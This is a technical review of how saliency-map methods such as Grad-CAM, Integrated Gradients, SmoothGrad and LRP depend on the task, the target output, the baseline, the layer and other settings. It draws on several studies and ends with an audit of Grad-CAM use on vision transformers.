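Two networks that learned different tasks should usually give different saliency maps for the same image. A network that names the animal in a photograph and one that names the landscape need different parts of the picture, so low agreement between their maps isn't a sign of poor reproducibility. A map that stays the same when the task changes is more worrying. Explaining a different output of the same network, such as another class or a probability instead of a logit, can change the map just as much.

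### Two heads on one backbone

Suppose a photograph shows a dog in a bamboo forest, and a frozen backbone produces two 2 by 2 feature maps. A¹ responds to dogs and has average a₁, while A² responds to bamboo and has average a₂. An object classification head computes a dog logit of 3a₁, and a scene classification head computes a forest logit of 2a₂. Dividing each head's weight by four, the number of cells in a map, gives Grad-CAM weights of 0.75 for A¹ in object classification and 0.5 for A² in scene classification.

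| Cell | A¹ (dog) | A² (bamboo) | Map for "dog" | Map for "forest" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Top right | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Bottom left | 4 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The two heatmaps have no bright cell in common, and their Spearman correlation is −1. Both use the same image, backbone and attribution method.

Trained heads rarely separate the evidence this cleanly. If most dogs in the training photographs stood in forests, the object head would probably give A² some weight too. With a dog logit of 3a₁ + 2a₂, the map for "dog" has a score of 3 on the dog and 1 on the bamboo. Including the bamboo is correct because the network uses it. How much the maps for two tasks should differ therefore depends on how strongly their labels are correlated in the training data.

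### Object and scene classifiers

Yang and Kim (2019), in *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance*, built a dataset by pasting cut-out objects from 10 classes, such as dogs and backpacks, at random positions into scenes from 10 classes, such as bedrooms and bamboo forests. Each of the 100 combinations has 1,000 images, so the object and scene labels are independent. Yang and Kim then fine-tuned one ResNet50 to predict the object and another to predict the scene, starting both from the same ImageNet weights.

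Before computing any maps, they removed parts of the images to check what each network relied on. Guessing would give an accuracy of 10 percent.

| Test images | Object classifier | Scene classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Object pasted into scene | 91.1% | 94.0% |
| Object on grey background | 93.1% | 9.8% |
| Scene without the object | 9.7% | 95.5% |

The object pixels are essential to one network and useless to the other, so a faithful map should score them much higher for the object classifier. To measure this, Yang and Kim rescaled each map to run from 0 to 1 and averaged the scores inside the object's outline over all correctly classified images. If G(f) is this average for network f, the model contrast score is

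$$\text{MCS} = G(f_{\text{object}}) - G(f_{\text{scene}}).$$

A method that ignores the change of task scores about 0.

Grad-CAM had the highest contrast score of the saliency methods, followed by SmoothGrad. The plain input gradient scored low. Only TCAV, which measures how strongly a concept such as "dog" affects a class but doesn't produce a map, scored higher than Grad-CAM. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, tended to give similar maps even when the importance of the features had changed.

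A second experiment changed the importance of the object gradually. Yang and Kim trained ten scene classifiers, adding a dog to every training image of one scene class for the first network, two classes for the second, and so on up to all ten. The dog was a strong clue to the scene when it appeared only in bamboo forests, and became less useful as more classes included it, until it was no clue at all. Removing the dog from pictures of bamboo forests lowered the first network's accuracy on them from 97 to 78 percent, but lowered the last network's only from 95 to 93 percent. Grad-CAM's scores for the dog closely followed its declining importance. The other saliency methods' scores changed much less, and Guided Backpropagation showed the dog's edges in every case.

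The contrast score may be biased against noisy maps. An input gradient often has a few very bright pixels, so after rescaling, the average over a region is low for any network. If that average falls from 0.15 to 0.05 between the two classifiers, the contrast score is 0.10. A Grad-CAM average that falls from 0.60 to 0.30 gives a score of 0.30, although the relative drop is smaller.

The input gradient did much better in two tests that compared images instead of networks. The first used the scene classifier and checked whether a region's score fell when a useless object covered useful scenery. Grad-CAM and the input gradient passed most often. For the second test, Yang and Kim adjusted the pixels of a pasted dog until the network's logits were almost the same with and without it. The dog still raised the region's score noticeably in over 80 percent of images for most methods other than Grad-CAM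 and the input gradient. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients multiply by pixel values, so a visible object can change their maps even if it doesn't affect the output.

### Informative or merely visible

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether attribution methods respond to what a network has learned or to whatever stands out in the picture. Every network learned to tell cats from dogs, but the researchers varied how well a translucent watermark predicted the correct label. They used the same photographs in every version of the training set and trained 25 networks on each version, using five random splits of the data and five sets of initial weights.

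| Training set | Dogs with watermark | Cats with watermark | AUC, confounded test | AUC, balanced test | AUC, no watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 80% | 20% | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 50% | 50% | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermark | 0% | 0% | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The confounded networks had learned to use the watermark as a shortcut, since their AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when the watermark no longer indicated the class. The balanced networks performed equally well on all three test sets.

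The researchers then computed maps for every test image with and without the watermark. They took absolute values and divided the average score of the watermark's pixels by that of the whole image, so a value of 1 means the watermark area scores the same as the image average. The table gives the results for cat pictures with a watermark. Its last row comes from a simple edge-detection filter that doesn't use a network.

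| Method | Confounded | Balanced | No watermark in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 1.89 | 1.72 | 2.44 |
| LRP, epsilon rule | 1.97 | 1.76 | 2.32 |
| LRP, alpha-beta rule | 2.11 | 1.77 | 3.18 |
| Deconvolution | 1.38 | 1.36 | 1.82 |
| Edge filter | 1.79 | 1.79 | 1.79 |

Without the watermark, the Integrated Gradients values for the same area were only 1.11, 1.03 and 1.17. The presence of a watermark explained 45 to 67 percent of the variation in these scores, depending on the method. The choice among the three training sets explained 8 to 31 percent, and the difference between confounded and balanced training explained 2 to 3 percent.

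A highlighted watermark is therefore weak evidence that a network uses it as a shortcut. Clark and colleagues apply this point to a well-known case from 2019, in which LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses. The watermark was correlated with the horse class, but their results suggest that LRP might have highlighted it even without that correlation.

The comparison between confounded and balanced networks is better evidence for this than the networks trained without watermarks. Those networks' AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on the balanced test images, so the unfamiliar watermark did affect them, and a map that highlights it may be faithful. Even a balanced network could use the watermark, for example to estimate the original pixels underneath, because a feature that doesn't predict the label on its own can still matter to the network's computation.

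The 2 to 3 percent figure also understates how sensitive the methods are to training, because the scores vary so much between individual pictures. Adding the watermark to a cat picture raised the Integrated Gradients score of the watermark area by 0.78 for confounded networks and 0.69 for balanced ones, a difference of 13 percent. For LRP with the alpha-beta rule, the increases were 1.10 and 0.79, a difference of 39 percent. Keeping the signs might separate the networks further, since the watermark should count as evidence for "dog" only in a confounded network.

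Clark and colleagues also reversed the colour encoding, so that 1 stood for black and 0 for white. The retrained networks were about as accurate as before, but with the epsilon rule of LRP, the watermark now lowered the area's score instead of raising it. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal for confounded and balanced networks. This method multiplies the averaged gradients by the input's difference from a baseline of zeros, and a bright watermark was now close to zero. Deconvolution and the alpha-beta rule still highlighted the watermark.

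These results don't contradict the high contrast scores that Yang and Kim found for Grad-CAM. Clark and colleagues tested neither Grad-CAM nor the plain input gradient, the two methods least misled by useless objects in Yang and Kim's study. The change in importance was also larger in that study, where the pasted object was the only useful part of the image for one network and useless for the other. The watermark that Clark and colleagues used was at most an extra clue beside the animal, so a method could detect the larger change and miss the smaller one. They also used a single small convolutional design, and larger networks might give different results.

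### Brain scans with known answers

Siegel, Cole and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Methods for Neuroimaging*, trained one architecture, a three-dimensional ResNet-50, on many tasks using about 45,000 brain scans. They left the scans unaltered and chose prediction targets that should depend on a known region, such as the volume of the caudate, a structure deep in the brain. Raw caudate volume correlates with head size and age, and a network could estimate it from other parts of the brain, so the researchers used regression to remove the part that measurements of other regions could predict and trained the network to predict the rest.

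To check the targets, they blanked out the region in every scan and trained new networks. For the brightness of the pallidum, another deep structure, the share of variance the network could predict fell from 0.74 to 0. The results were similar for the other targets in the table below.

A map counted as a hit if the correct region was among its three highest-scoring regions. It counted as a false alarm if it had scores more than 2 centimetres from the correct region that were above the 99th percentile of the scores within that distance. The table gives the share of maps with each result for Grad-CAM on the last convolutional layer and for LRP with one of the four sets of rules tested.

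| Target | Grad-CAM, hits | SmoothGrad, hits | LRP, false alarms | SmoothGrad, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pallidum, brightness | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.28 | 0.01 |
| Putamen, brightness | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.48 | 0.01 |
| Caudate, volume | 0.84 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.00 |
| Hippocampus, volume | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.68 | 0.00 |
| Short insular gyrus, thickness | 0.00 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.04 |
| Postcentral gyrus, thickness | 0.14 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.22 |
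| Orbital gyrus, area | 0.68 | 0.99 | 0.32 | 0.05 |
| Gyrus rectus, area | 0.61 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.02 |

Grad-CAM found the caudate in 84 percent of scans but never found the nearby putamen. Using earlier layers improved results for some targets and worsened them for others, so the choice of layer alone doesn't explain the failures. Success on one task would have been little evidence of how well Grad-CAM works on another.

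The false alarms are harder to interpret because removing the shared variation can make other regions useful. Suppose the target region's size is a = g + r, where g depends on head size and r is specific to the region, and another region's size is b = g. The corrected target is r, which a network can compute as a − b. If the researchers blank out the target region, only b remains, which contains no information about r, so the prediction fails as intended. But the gradient with respect to b is −1, the same magnitude as the gradient with respect to a, so a faithful map would mark both regions.

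Siegel and colleagues acknowledge that networks may use other regions in this way, but argue that biomedical maps should prioritize the region directly related to the target. Some of LRP's false alarms could therefore mark regions the network did use. SmoothGrad's low false-alarm rate would still be possible if the network relied only slightly on each of many regions.

The ranking of the methods reversed when the researchers applied them to an ImageNet classifier. Compared with outlines of the objects in the photographs, the LRP and Grad-CAM maps scored high and the SmoothGrad maps comparatively low. They attribute the reversal to design choices that suit photographs, with their large, sharp-edged objects, better than brain scans. The two tests also define correctness differently. The blanking experiments show that the brain networks needed the target region, but an object's outline doesn't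 show which pixels a classifier used, since it may also rely on the background.

In another of their experiments, the choice of saliency method would have changed a medical conclusion. They trained a network to estimate people's age from brain scans and compared its saliency maps for 142 people with multiple sclerosis and matched healthy people. Both the disease and ageing enlarge the ventricles, the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. LRP, Grad-CAM and Guided Backpropagation gave the area around the ventricles higher scores in patients than in healthy people, which suggests that the network treated the damage as a sign of age. SmoothGrad, DeepLIFT and gradient times input gave it lower scores in patients, as if the network had learned to discount the damage. This task has no known correct explanation to check the maps against. SmoothGrad's good results on the other brain tasks are a reason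 to prefer its result here, but the reversal on photographs shows that good results on some tasks don't always carry over to others.

### From logits to probabilities

Even with the network, image and task fixed, the analyst still has to choose which number to explain. Write zᵢ for the logit of class i. The softmax probability and its logarithm are

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \log p_i = z_i - \log\sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

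The gradient of the last term is the average of all the logit gradients, each weighted by the probability of its class. The gradient of log pᵢ is also the gradient of pᵢ divided by pᵢ, so

$$\nabla p_i = p_i\Big(\nabla z_i - \sum_j p_j \nabla z_j\Big).$$

With two classes and p₁ = 0.99, this becomes

$$\nabla p_1 = 0.99\,(\nabla z_1 - 0.99\,\nabla z_1 - 0.01\,\nabla z_2) = 0.0099\,(\nabla z_1 - \nabla z_2).$$

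The probability map subtracts the other class's logit gradient from the logit map and multiplies the result by p₁(1 − p₁). This factor is 0.25 when p₁ = 0.5 and 0.0099 when p₁ = 0.99. Rescaling each map for display removes the factor but not the subtraction. Averaging probability maps over a dataset without rescaling them gives an image with p₁ = 0.5 about 25 times the weight of one with p₁ = 0.99 and logit gradients of the same size.

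For more than two classes, Wang and Wang, in *Why Not Other Classes?*, write the same result as a weighted contrast. Taking the target class t out of the sum gives

$$\nabla p_t = p_t(1-p_t)\Big(\nabla z_t - \sum_{s\neq t}\alpha_s \nabla z_s\Big), \qquad \alpha_s = \frac{p_s}{1-p_t}.$$

The weights αₛ add up to 1, and the most probable non-target class has the largest weight. One backward pass from the probability therefore gives a map that compares the target with all other classes. The formula also holds for Grad-CAM without the final ReLU, because the map is then a linear function of the gradients. The probability map for Integrated Gradients also compares the target with the other classes, but the weights are not fixed because the probabilities change along the path from the baseline.

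Explaining the probability instead of the logit avoids the ambiguity in the earlier cat-and-dog example, where two softmax heads gave the same probabilities but different logit maps. The cat logit minus the dog logit is the same for both heads, so both give the same map for the cat's probability, 2A¹ − 2A² up to a constant factor.

Binary classifiers with a single output don't have this ambiguity, and they have no other class to subtract. Their probability p is the sigmoid of one logit, so the input gradients of the probability and the logit differ only by the factor p(1 − p).

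### Why this class, and why not another

A logit map shows what raises a class's score, whether or not it also raises the scores of other classes, while a probability map shows what favours that class over the others. In an example from Wang and Wang, a network gave a seabird a probability of 0.731 of being a northern fulmar and 0.221 of being a black-footed albatross. Standard Grad-CAM highlighted the bird for both classes. When they blurred the areas that counted against "albatross" in the logit map, the albatross probability fell below 0.05 instead of rising. When they blurred the areas that counted against it in the probability map, the albatross probability rose to 0.835.

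Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the main experiments with their own code. In one experiment, they trained a VGG-16 network to recognize 200 kinds of bird and selected images whose second most likely class had a probability above 0.1. They kept only the areas of each image where a Grad-CAM map was positive, or only those where it was negative, and blurred the rest. The table shows the resulting probability of each of the top two classes as a share of their combined probability. Before blurring, this share was about 0.71 for the first class and 0.29 for the second in both the original study and the reproduction.

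| Class and areas kept | Original, logit map | Original, probability map | Repeat, logit map | Repeat, probability map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First class, positive | 0.752 | 0.845 | 0.747 | 0.858 |
| First class, negative | 0.440 | 0.248 | 0.428 | 0.271 |
| Second class, positive | 0.406 | 0.776 | 0.461 | 0.759 |
| Second class, negative | 0.418 | 0.137 | 0.402 | 0.199 |

The two studies' results agree well, considering that the second team trained its own network. In both, keeping only the areas with negative scores in the second class's logit map raised that class's relative probability from 0.29 to about 0.4, the opposite of what a reader would expect. Doing the same with the probability map lowered it, as expected.

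This doesn't make probability maps more faithful in general. Eriksson and colleagues point out that the experiment measures success by the probability, so a map computed from the probability should be expected to do better. They found that changing pixels in the direction of the logit gradient raised the logit, while changing them in the direction of the contrastive gradient raised the probability and the accuracy. Wang and Wang themselves found that logit maps located the object better, which may be what a user wants.

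Eriksson and colleagues could not reproduce the appearance of the heatmaps. In the original study, the logit maps had much larger positive than negative areas, but in the repeat, the negative areas of the Grad-CAM logit maps were much larger in every image shown. Eriksson's team suspected that the two studies converted raw scores to colours differently, but the original paper didn't describe that step in enough detail to check. The images also differed, because the original ones didn't meet the probability threshold with the new network.

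The paper's description of its method created other obstacles. The paper gave the limit on pixel changes as 0.001, but its authors confirmed on request that they had used 0.003. An equation for keeping the changes within that limit was wrong, and the paper didn't mention that its VGG-16 included batch normalization.

The choice between logit and probability matters less when one class dominates. Eriksson and colleagues repeated the blurring test on images whose second class had a probability below 0.1. Keeping the positive areas gave the first class a relative probability of 0.981 with the logit map and 0.979 with the probability map. They attribute this similarity to the lack of a strong second class, which means the gradients of the many unlikely classes largely cancel when averaged. The negative areas still differed, with relative probabilities of 0.442 and 0.351 respectively. The similarity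 depends on having many unlikely classes. With only two classes, the probability map subtracts the full gradient of the other logit, however unlikely that class is.

In a two-class model, saliency maps computed from the class probabilities are exact negatives of each other, because the probabilities sum to 1. Grad-CAM's usual ReLU sets negative values to zero, so the two heatmaps can't overlap. Separate heatmaps for "healthy" and "diseased" therefore result from explaining probabilities and aren't evidence that the network uses a different region to identify each condition.

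It is often unclear whether a published map explains the logit or the probability. Wang and Wang note that classifiers in PyTorch, a widely used software framework, usually output logits and leave out the softmax. Passing such a model to an explanation tool produces a map of the logit, even with methods that Wang and Wang regard as intended for probabilities, such as Integrated Gradients.

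## Layers, baselines and other settings that a method's name leaves open

Two analysts who both use Grad-CAM, or both use Integrated Gradients, can get different maps for the same network, image and output, because each method's formula contains quantities that the analyst has to choose.

| Setting | Methods that need it | What it determines |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | Grad-CAM | Which feature maps enter the sum, and how fine their grid is |
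| Baseline | Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT | What the image is compared with |
| Number of path steps | Integrated Gradients | The numerical error |
| Noise level | SmoothGrad | How far from the image the method collects gradients |
| Number of noisy copies | SmoothGrad | The sampling error |
| Aggregation over channels | Input gradient, SmoothGrad, Integrated Gradients | How three colour scores become one |

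Adding path steps or noisy copies brings the map closer to a fixed limit, so more computation can largely remove the effect of how many are used. The other four settings and the choice between logit and probability determine what that limit is.

### The layer

Grad-CAM users usually choose the last convolutional layer because it responds to patterns that distinguish classes, although its grid is coarse. Shallower layers can have 56 by 56 cells for a 224-pixel image, but their maps are noisier and less specific to the class, as *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) explains.

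Rebuffi and colleagues measured the effect of layer depth with the pointing game, which counts how often the highest point of a map lands on the object. On a standard set of photographs, Grad-CAM scored 90.3 percent at the best layer of a ResNet50. At most layers it scored below 69.6 percent, which is the score for always pointing at the centre of the image.

They trace this failure to the averaging in the Grad-CAM formula. Every cell of the grid gets the same weights αₖ, so the map can separate a cat from a dog only if some feature maps respond to one and not the other, which is rare in early layers. Multiplying each activation by its own gradient, as HiResCAM does, lets the weights vary from cell to cell. A version of this product without the final ReLU scored 90.2 percent at its best layer and 91.2 percent when Rebuffi and colleagues combined the maps from several layers.

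The grid also limits how precisely a map can locate a small object. Shahbodaghkhan, Amirmazlaghani and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Fusion CAM*, estimate how many cells an object occupies by multiplying its share of the image by the total number of cells. A tumour that fills 3 percent of a scan covers about 1.5 cells of a 7 by 7 grid and about 6 cells of a 14 by 14 grid. They argue that an object should span at least two cells in each direction, or four in total, for the map's peak to land on it reliably. In their experiments on brain scans and photographs, adding a finer layer raised the pointing-game score by 21 percentage points for the smallest objects and by 1 point for the largest.

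Even "the last layer" of a ResNet can mean either the last block or the final convolution inside it. The block's output goes straight into a spatial average, so the gradient is the same in every cell, and Grad-CAM and HiResCAM give identical maps. A ReLU after the convolution blocks the gradient in some cells, so the two methods can differ at the convolution's output. In DenseNet-201, *CASE* found unusually sparse activations at the final convolution and concluded that the choice of layer significantly affects the explanation.

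### The baseline

Suppose a network has one input, the brightness x of a pixel, and computes f(x) = x². For a grey pixel with x = 0.5, the output is 0.25, and the gradient at any point on the path is 2x.

| Baseline | Average gradient on the path | Distance from baseline | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black (0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| White (1) | 1.5 | −0.5 | −0.75 |

The prediction is the same in both rows, but the pixel's score changes sign with the baseline. Both scores are correct, because the pixel raises the output compared with black and lowers it compared with white.

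With one input, completeness fixes the attribution at f(x) − f(x′). With several inputs, the baseline also affects how the method divides the total. For f = x₁x₂ at the point (2, 1), where the output is 2, a baseline of (0, 0) gives each input a score of 1, while a baseline of (1, 0) gives 0.5 to x₁ and 1.5 to x₂. The output is zero at both baselines, so the common advice to choose a baseline with an output near zero doesn't determine the scores.

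When Integrated Gradients uses a black baseline, the dark parts of an object never appear on the map, as *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) points out. Gradient times input has the same drawback.

Sarpong and Commey list several alternative baselines, including the average input, a blurred copy of the image, and random training examples, for which the analyst averages the results. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes that an explicit baseline makes the question clear, but warns that an average state may never occur in reality. An average photograph, for example, is a featureless blur, and the network's behaviour on it may be a poor guide to its behaviour on real images.

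The choice of baseline can reverse a comparison between methods. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) tested three baselines on 500 ImageNet images with a ResNet18. The score in the table is higher if restoring a map's top pixels raises the network's output quickly and removing them lowers it quickly. Guided Integrated Gradients is a variant that adapts the path to the network.

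| Method | Zero baseline | Average colour | Blurred copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.156 | 0.272 | 0.304 |
| Guided Integrated Gradients | 0.254 | 0.332 | 0.288 |

The guided variant does better with the first two baselines and worse with the blurred copy. The test must fill in the removed pixels, and the values it uses could favour whichever baseline resembles them.

*Visual-TCAV* (2024) found much less sensitivity to the baseline. It applies Integrated Gradients to a layer's feature maps to measure how much a concept, such as stripes, contributes to a class. Images ranked by concept score stayed in largely the same order when average feature maps or random noise replaced a baseline of zeros. This test is less demanding than comparing pixel maps, because each image gets a single score, in which changes at different locations can cancel out.

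### The number of path steps

*Riemann Sum Optimization for Accurate Integrated Gradients Computation* (2024) gives a bound on the error of Integrated Gradients when it is computed with m equal steps. The bound shrinks in proportion to 1/m and grows with how quickly the gradient changes along the path, so the number of steps needed depends on the network. *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks* (2021) found that 128 steps were enough for AlexNet, an early convolutional network, compared with a 300-step reference. *Self-Critique and Refinement for Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2025) used 500 steps for the language models Falcon, Llama and Mistral, and 1,000 for Qwen, which converged more slowly.

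The completeness check can miss errors in individual scores because they can cancel in the total. *A Polynomial Architecture-Attribution Co-Design Framework for Exact Aumann-Shapley Attribution in GNNs* (2026) proves that the gap between the sum of the scores and f(x) − f(x′) equals the numerical integration error in the total. For example, for f = x₁² − x₂² at (1, 1) with a baseline of zeros, the exact scores are 1 and −1. Integrating in a single step doubles them to 2 and −2, but the total is still zero, so the check finds no error. Ten steps give 1.1 and −1.1.

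Comparing the map with one computed from many more steps avoids this problem. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (2026) made this comparison for a related method that scores not pixels but paths through a network. The error in the total was below 1 percent of the output difference even at the lowest step counts. At 64 steps, the overlap between the top-scoring paths and the reference exceeded 0.9 on the vast majority of images.

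### Noise level and number of copies

*SAM* (Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen, 2020) examined how sensitive seven attribution methods were to their settings. It used 1,735 ImageNet photographs that four classifiers all labelled correctly. The classifiers were GoogLeNet, ResNet-50 and a version of each trained to resist small adversarial changes to the pixels.

One SmoothGrad experiment held the noise level at 0.15 and compared the map from 50 noisy copies of an image with maps from 100, 200, 500 and 800. The maps hardly changed for robust networks but changed more for ordinary networks on all three similarity measures used, although the ordinary networks' maps could look stable to the eye.

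Sampling error explains why the type of network matters. If a pixel's gradient varies between noisy copies of an image with a standard deviation ten times its mean, averaging over 50 copies leaves an error 1.4 times as large as the mean, and averaging over 800 still leaves an error of about a third of the mean. The gradients of robust networks vary much less under noise, so 50 copies give a more accurate average.

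Bansal and colleagues also found that smoothing can make different networks' saliency maps look alike. As they averaged over more noisy copies of the image, the ordinary ResNet's SmoothGrad map became more similar to the robust ResNet's plain gradient. For one photograph, the SSIM rose from 0.52 with no smoothing to 0.74 with 800 copies. They warn that this could mislead users, but the rise isn't necessarily an error, because removing noise may reveal features that both networks use. Smoother maps also tend to score higher on similarity measures.

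Increasing the noise level σ has a different effect from adding copies, because it changes the average that SmoothGrad estimates. Ye and Farnia analysed this in 2024 as a trade-off between stability and fidelity. Their stability error measures how much the map changes when one training example changes. Their fidelity error is the expected distance between the smoothed map and the original one, so it measures closeness to the raw gradient, which may itself be unfaithful to the model. For an input with d values, the upper bounds have the form

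$$\text{stability error} \le B\left(\frac{K}{\sigma}\right)^{\frac{1}{1+\beta c}}, \qquad \text{fidelity error} \le \Lambda\,\sigma\sqrt{d}.$$

B is the bound for the unsmoothed gradient, and K and Λ depend on the sizes of the network's weights. The constant c sets the learning rate, and β limits how abruptly the gradient of the training loss can change. If βc = 1, doubling σ divides the stability bound by 1.4 and doubles the fidelity bound. These are worst-case limits, so they don't identify the best σ for a particular network.

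In experiments on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, as the noise level σ increased, the distance between the maps of separately trained networks fell and the distance from the unsmoothed maps rose. The fall alone is weak evidence of agreement, because it would also occur if smoothing merely shrank all the scores. However, the top-k overlap also rose. The table shows the overlap of the top 500 pixels for pairs of publicly released networks, with σ at 15 percent of the pixel range and 100 noisy copies.

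| Networks compared | Method | Unsmoothed | Smoothed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two ResNet50 releases with different training recipes | Input gradient | 0.050 | 0.092 |
| Same two releases | Grad-CAM | 0.070 | 0.165 |
| ResNet50 and Swin-T, a transformer | Input gradient | 0.025 | 0.068 |
| Swin-T and ConvNeXt-T | Integrated Gradients | 0.053 | 0.121 |

Smoothing increased the overlap by a factor of about two or more, but most of the top pixels still differed. In the last row, SSIM fell from 0.268 to 0.242 while the overlap rose. Ye and Farnia recommend choosing σ according to purpose, because finding the cause of a misclassification requires fidelity to the particular network, while studying the data requires stability.

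### Combining the colour channels

The rule that combines a pixel's three colour gradients can change which pixel ranks highest.

| Pixel | Red, green, blue gradients | Largest absolute value | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5, −0.5, 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

The sum measures how the output responds when all three colour values rise equally. At pixel A, the output doesn't respond to that change, but it does respond if the pixel becomes redder and less green. The maximum rule shows this sensitivity to colour but not its direction. For Integrated Gradients, summing over the colours preserves completeness, while taking absolute values or maxima generally doesn't.

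The same choice between the maximum and the sum arises with the channels of a hidden layer. Rebuffi and colleagues compared the two rules for gradients in the pointing game, using the best layer for each. The maximum scored 83.9 percent on ResNet50 and 86.6 percent on VGG16, while the sum scored 80.0 and 76.8 percent. But the sum distinguished better between classes, giving negatively correlated maps for the most and least likely classes.

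The rule for combining values into a map also affects how the map looks. *Explaining, Evaluating and Enhancing Neural Networks' Learned Representations* (2022) found that averaging absolute values gives dense maps, while using the variance gives sparser ones. Taking absolute values can also remove the map's link to the class. When *Rethinking Positive Aggregation and Propagation of Gradients in Gradient-based Saliency Methods* (2020) added an absolute value to Grad-CAM before summing the channels, the maps showed silhouettes of prominent objects that seemed irrelevant to the predicted class.

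### Why average scores can hide the effect

A benchmark can give nearly the same average score for two settings even if they produce different maps for individual images. Bansal and colleagues varied the number of SmoothGrad copies, the random seed of two other methods, and the size of the grey patch in an occlusion test. They scored each map on how well it located the object, and on how the network's output changed when they removed or restored the pixels the map ranked highest. The standard deviation of an image's localization score across settings averaged 51 percent of the mean score for ordinary networks and 31 percent for robust ones.

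Changing the size of a 53-pixel occlusion patch by one pixel left the maps almost identical by SSIM, but localization scores varied with a standard deviation of about 10 percent of their mean. Averages over the whole dataset didn't show how sensitive individual explanations were to this change.

Some settings change the dataset average much more than others. On the test that restores pixels, changing LIME's number of image segments produced a standard deviation 130 times as large as changing its random seed. A new seed raises the scores of some images and lowers those of others, so its effects mostly cancel in the average, while changing the number of segments probably shifts many scores in the same direction. A benchmark average is therefore a poor test of whether one patient's map depends on the seed.

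Analysts also can't rely on benchmarks alone to choose the settings. *Challenges in explaining deep learning models for data with biological variation* (2024) points out that no single metric measures the overall quality of an explanation, and that the metrics have settings of their own.

### Grad-CAM on vision transformers

Grad-CAM leaves even more settings open on a vision transformer, because the network has no convolutional feature maps. ViT-B/16, a common version, turns a 224-pixel image into a 14 by 14 grid of patch tokens of 768 numbers each, plus a class token.

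The tokens pass through 12 blocks. Each block first normalizes the tokens. Twelve attention heads then compute how much each token should draw on every other token, and mix their contents in those proportions. The block adds the result to the original tokens and normalizes again. It then passes each token through a small network called an MLP and adds that output too.

*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) identifies six tensors in each block that could replace the feature maps.

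| Tensor | Size in ViT-B/16 | What it contains |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens after first normalization | 197 × 768 | Patch contents before this block mixes them |
| Attention matrices | 12 × 197 × 197 | How strongly each token draws on the others |
| Outputs of the attention heads | 12 × 197 × 64 | Mixed contents, separately for each head |
| Tokens after second normalization | 197 × 768 | Patch contents after mixing |
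| MLP output | 197 × 768 | What the MLP adds to each token |
| Block output | 197 × 768 | The tokens passed to the next block |

For a tensor with 768 numbers per token, the analyst can drop the class token, arrange the other 196 tokens on a 14 by 14 grid, and treat each of the 768 positions as a feature map. For an attention matrix, the analyst can take the row of attention weights from the class token to the patches and treat the 12 heads as channels. The first maps describe the contents of patches, while the second describe connections between tokens. Attention also mixes information from the whole image, so a deep patch token may no longer describe only its own patch.

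The method's name also doesn't specify how to compute the weights αₖ. An analyst can average the gradient over the patch tokens, which resembles the original method, or use only the class token's gradient.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Patch 1, value | 2 | 0 |
| Patch 2, value | 1 | 3 |
| Gradient averaged over patches | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| Gradient of the class token | −0.1 | 0.5 |

With the averaged gradient, patch 1 scores 0.6 and patch 2 scores 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, so the map highlights patch 1. With the class token's gradient, patch 1 scores −0.2, which the ReLU turns into 0, and patch 2 scores 1.4, so the map highlights patch 2 instead.

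In a transformer's last block, averaging over patches can produce an almost blank map. The classification head receives only the class token, so after the last attention step the patch tokens can no longer affect the output and their gradients are zero. The usual advice to choose the last layer can therefore fail completely on a transformer.

Another choice is whether to add the heads' scores before or after applying the ReLU. If a patch scores 2 in one head and −2 in another, adding first gives 0, while applying the ReLU to each score first gives 2.

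The target output also varies, especially in models that process both images and text. The analyst may take the gradient of a score for how well a caption matches the image, and can compute a separate map for each word. Wall and colleagues show an example in which the highlighted area changes with both the word and the layer.

ViT-B/16 has 144 versions of Grad-CAM, given its 12 blocks, six tensors per block and two kinds of weights, before any choice about heads or target. Wall and colleagues computed such maps for one photograph of a terrier. Some highlighted the dog, while others highlighted its surroundings or looked almost inverted, and intermediate layers often looked more plausible than the last. An author could therefore choose the most convincing picture from a large set and still accurately call it Grad-CAM. One photograph can't establish how often maps differ this much, and a plausible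 map isn't necessarily faithful.

### An audit of 175 papers

In the same study, from August 2026, Wall and colleagues checked how published papers handle these choices. They searched three public collections for papers from 2021 onwards and screened about 550 candidates by hand. They found 175 that applied Grad-CAM or a closely related method to a vision transformer, and classified them by the support they gave for doing so.

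| Support for using Grad-CAM on a transformer | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Justified the adaptation or cited earlier work for it | 26 | 15% |
| Cited such work without stating that they used its method | 18 | 10% |
| Cited only a software library | 17 | 10% |
| Cited only methods designed for convolutional networks | 101 | 58% |
| Cited no earlier work on Grad-CAM | 13 | 7% |

Of the 26 papers in the top row, 13 described their own adaptation and the other 13 reused one of those. Eight of the papers that reused one took it from ALBEF, a model that links images and text. Five of the papers that described their own adaptation did not specify exactly which tensor they used.

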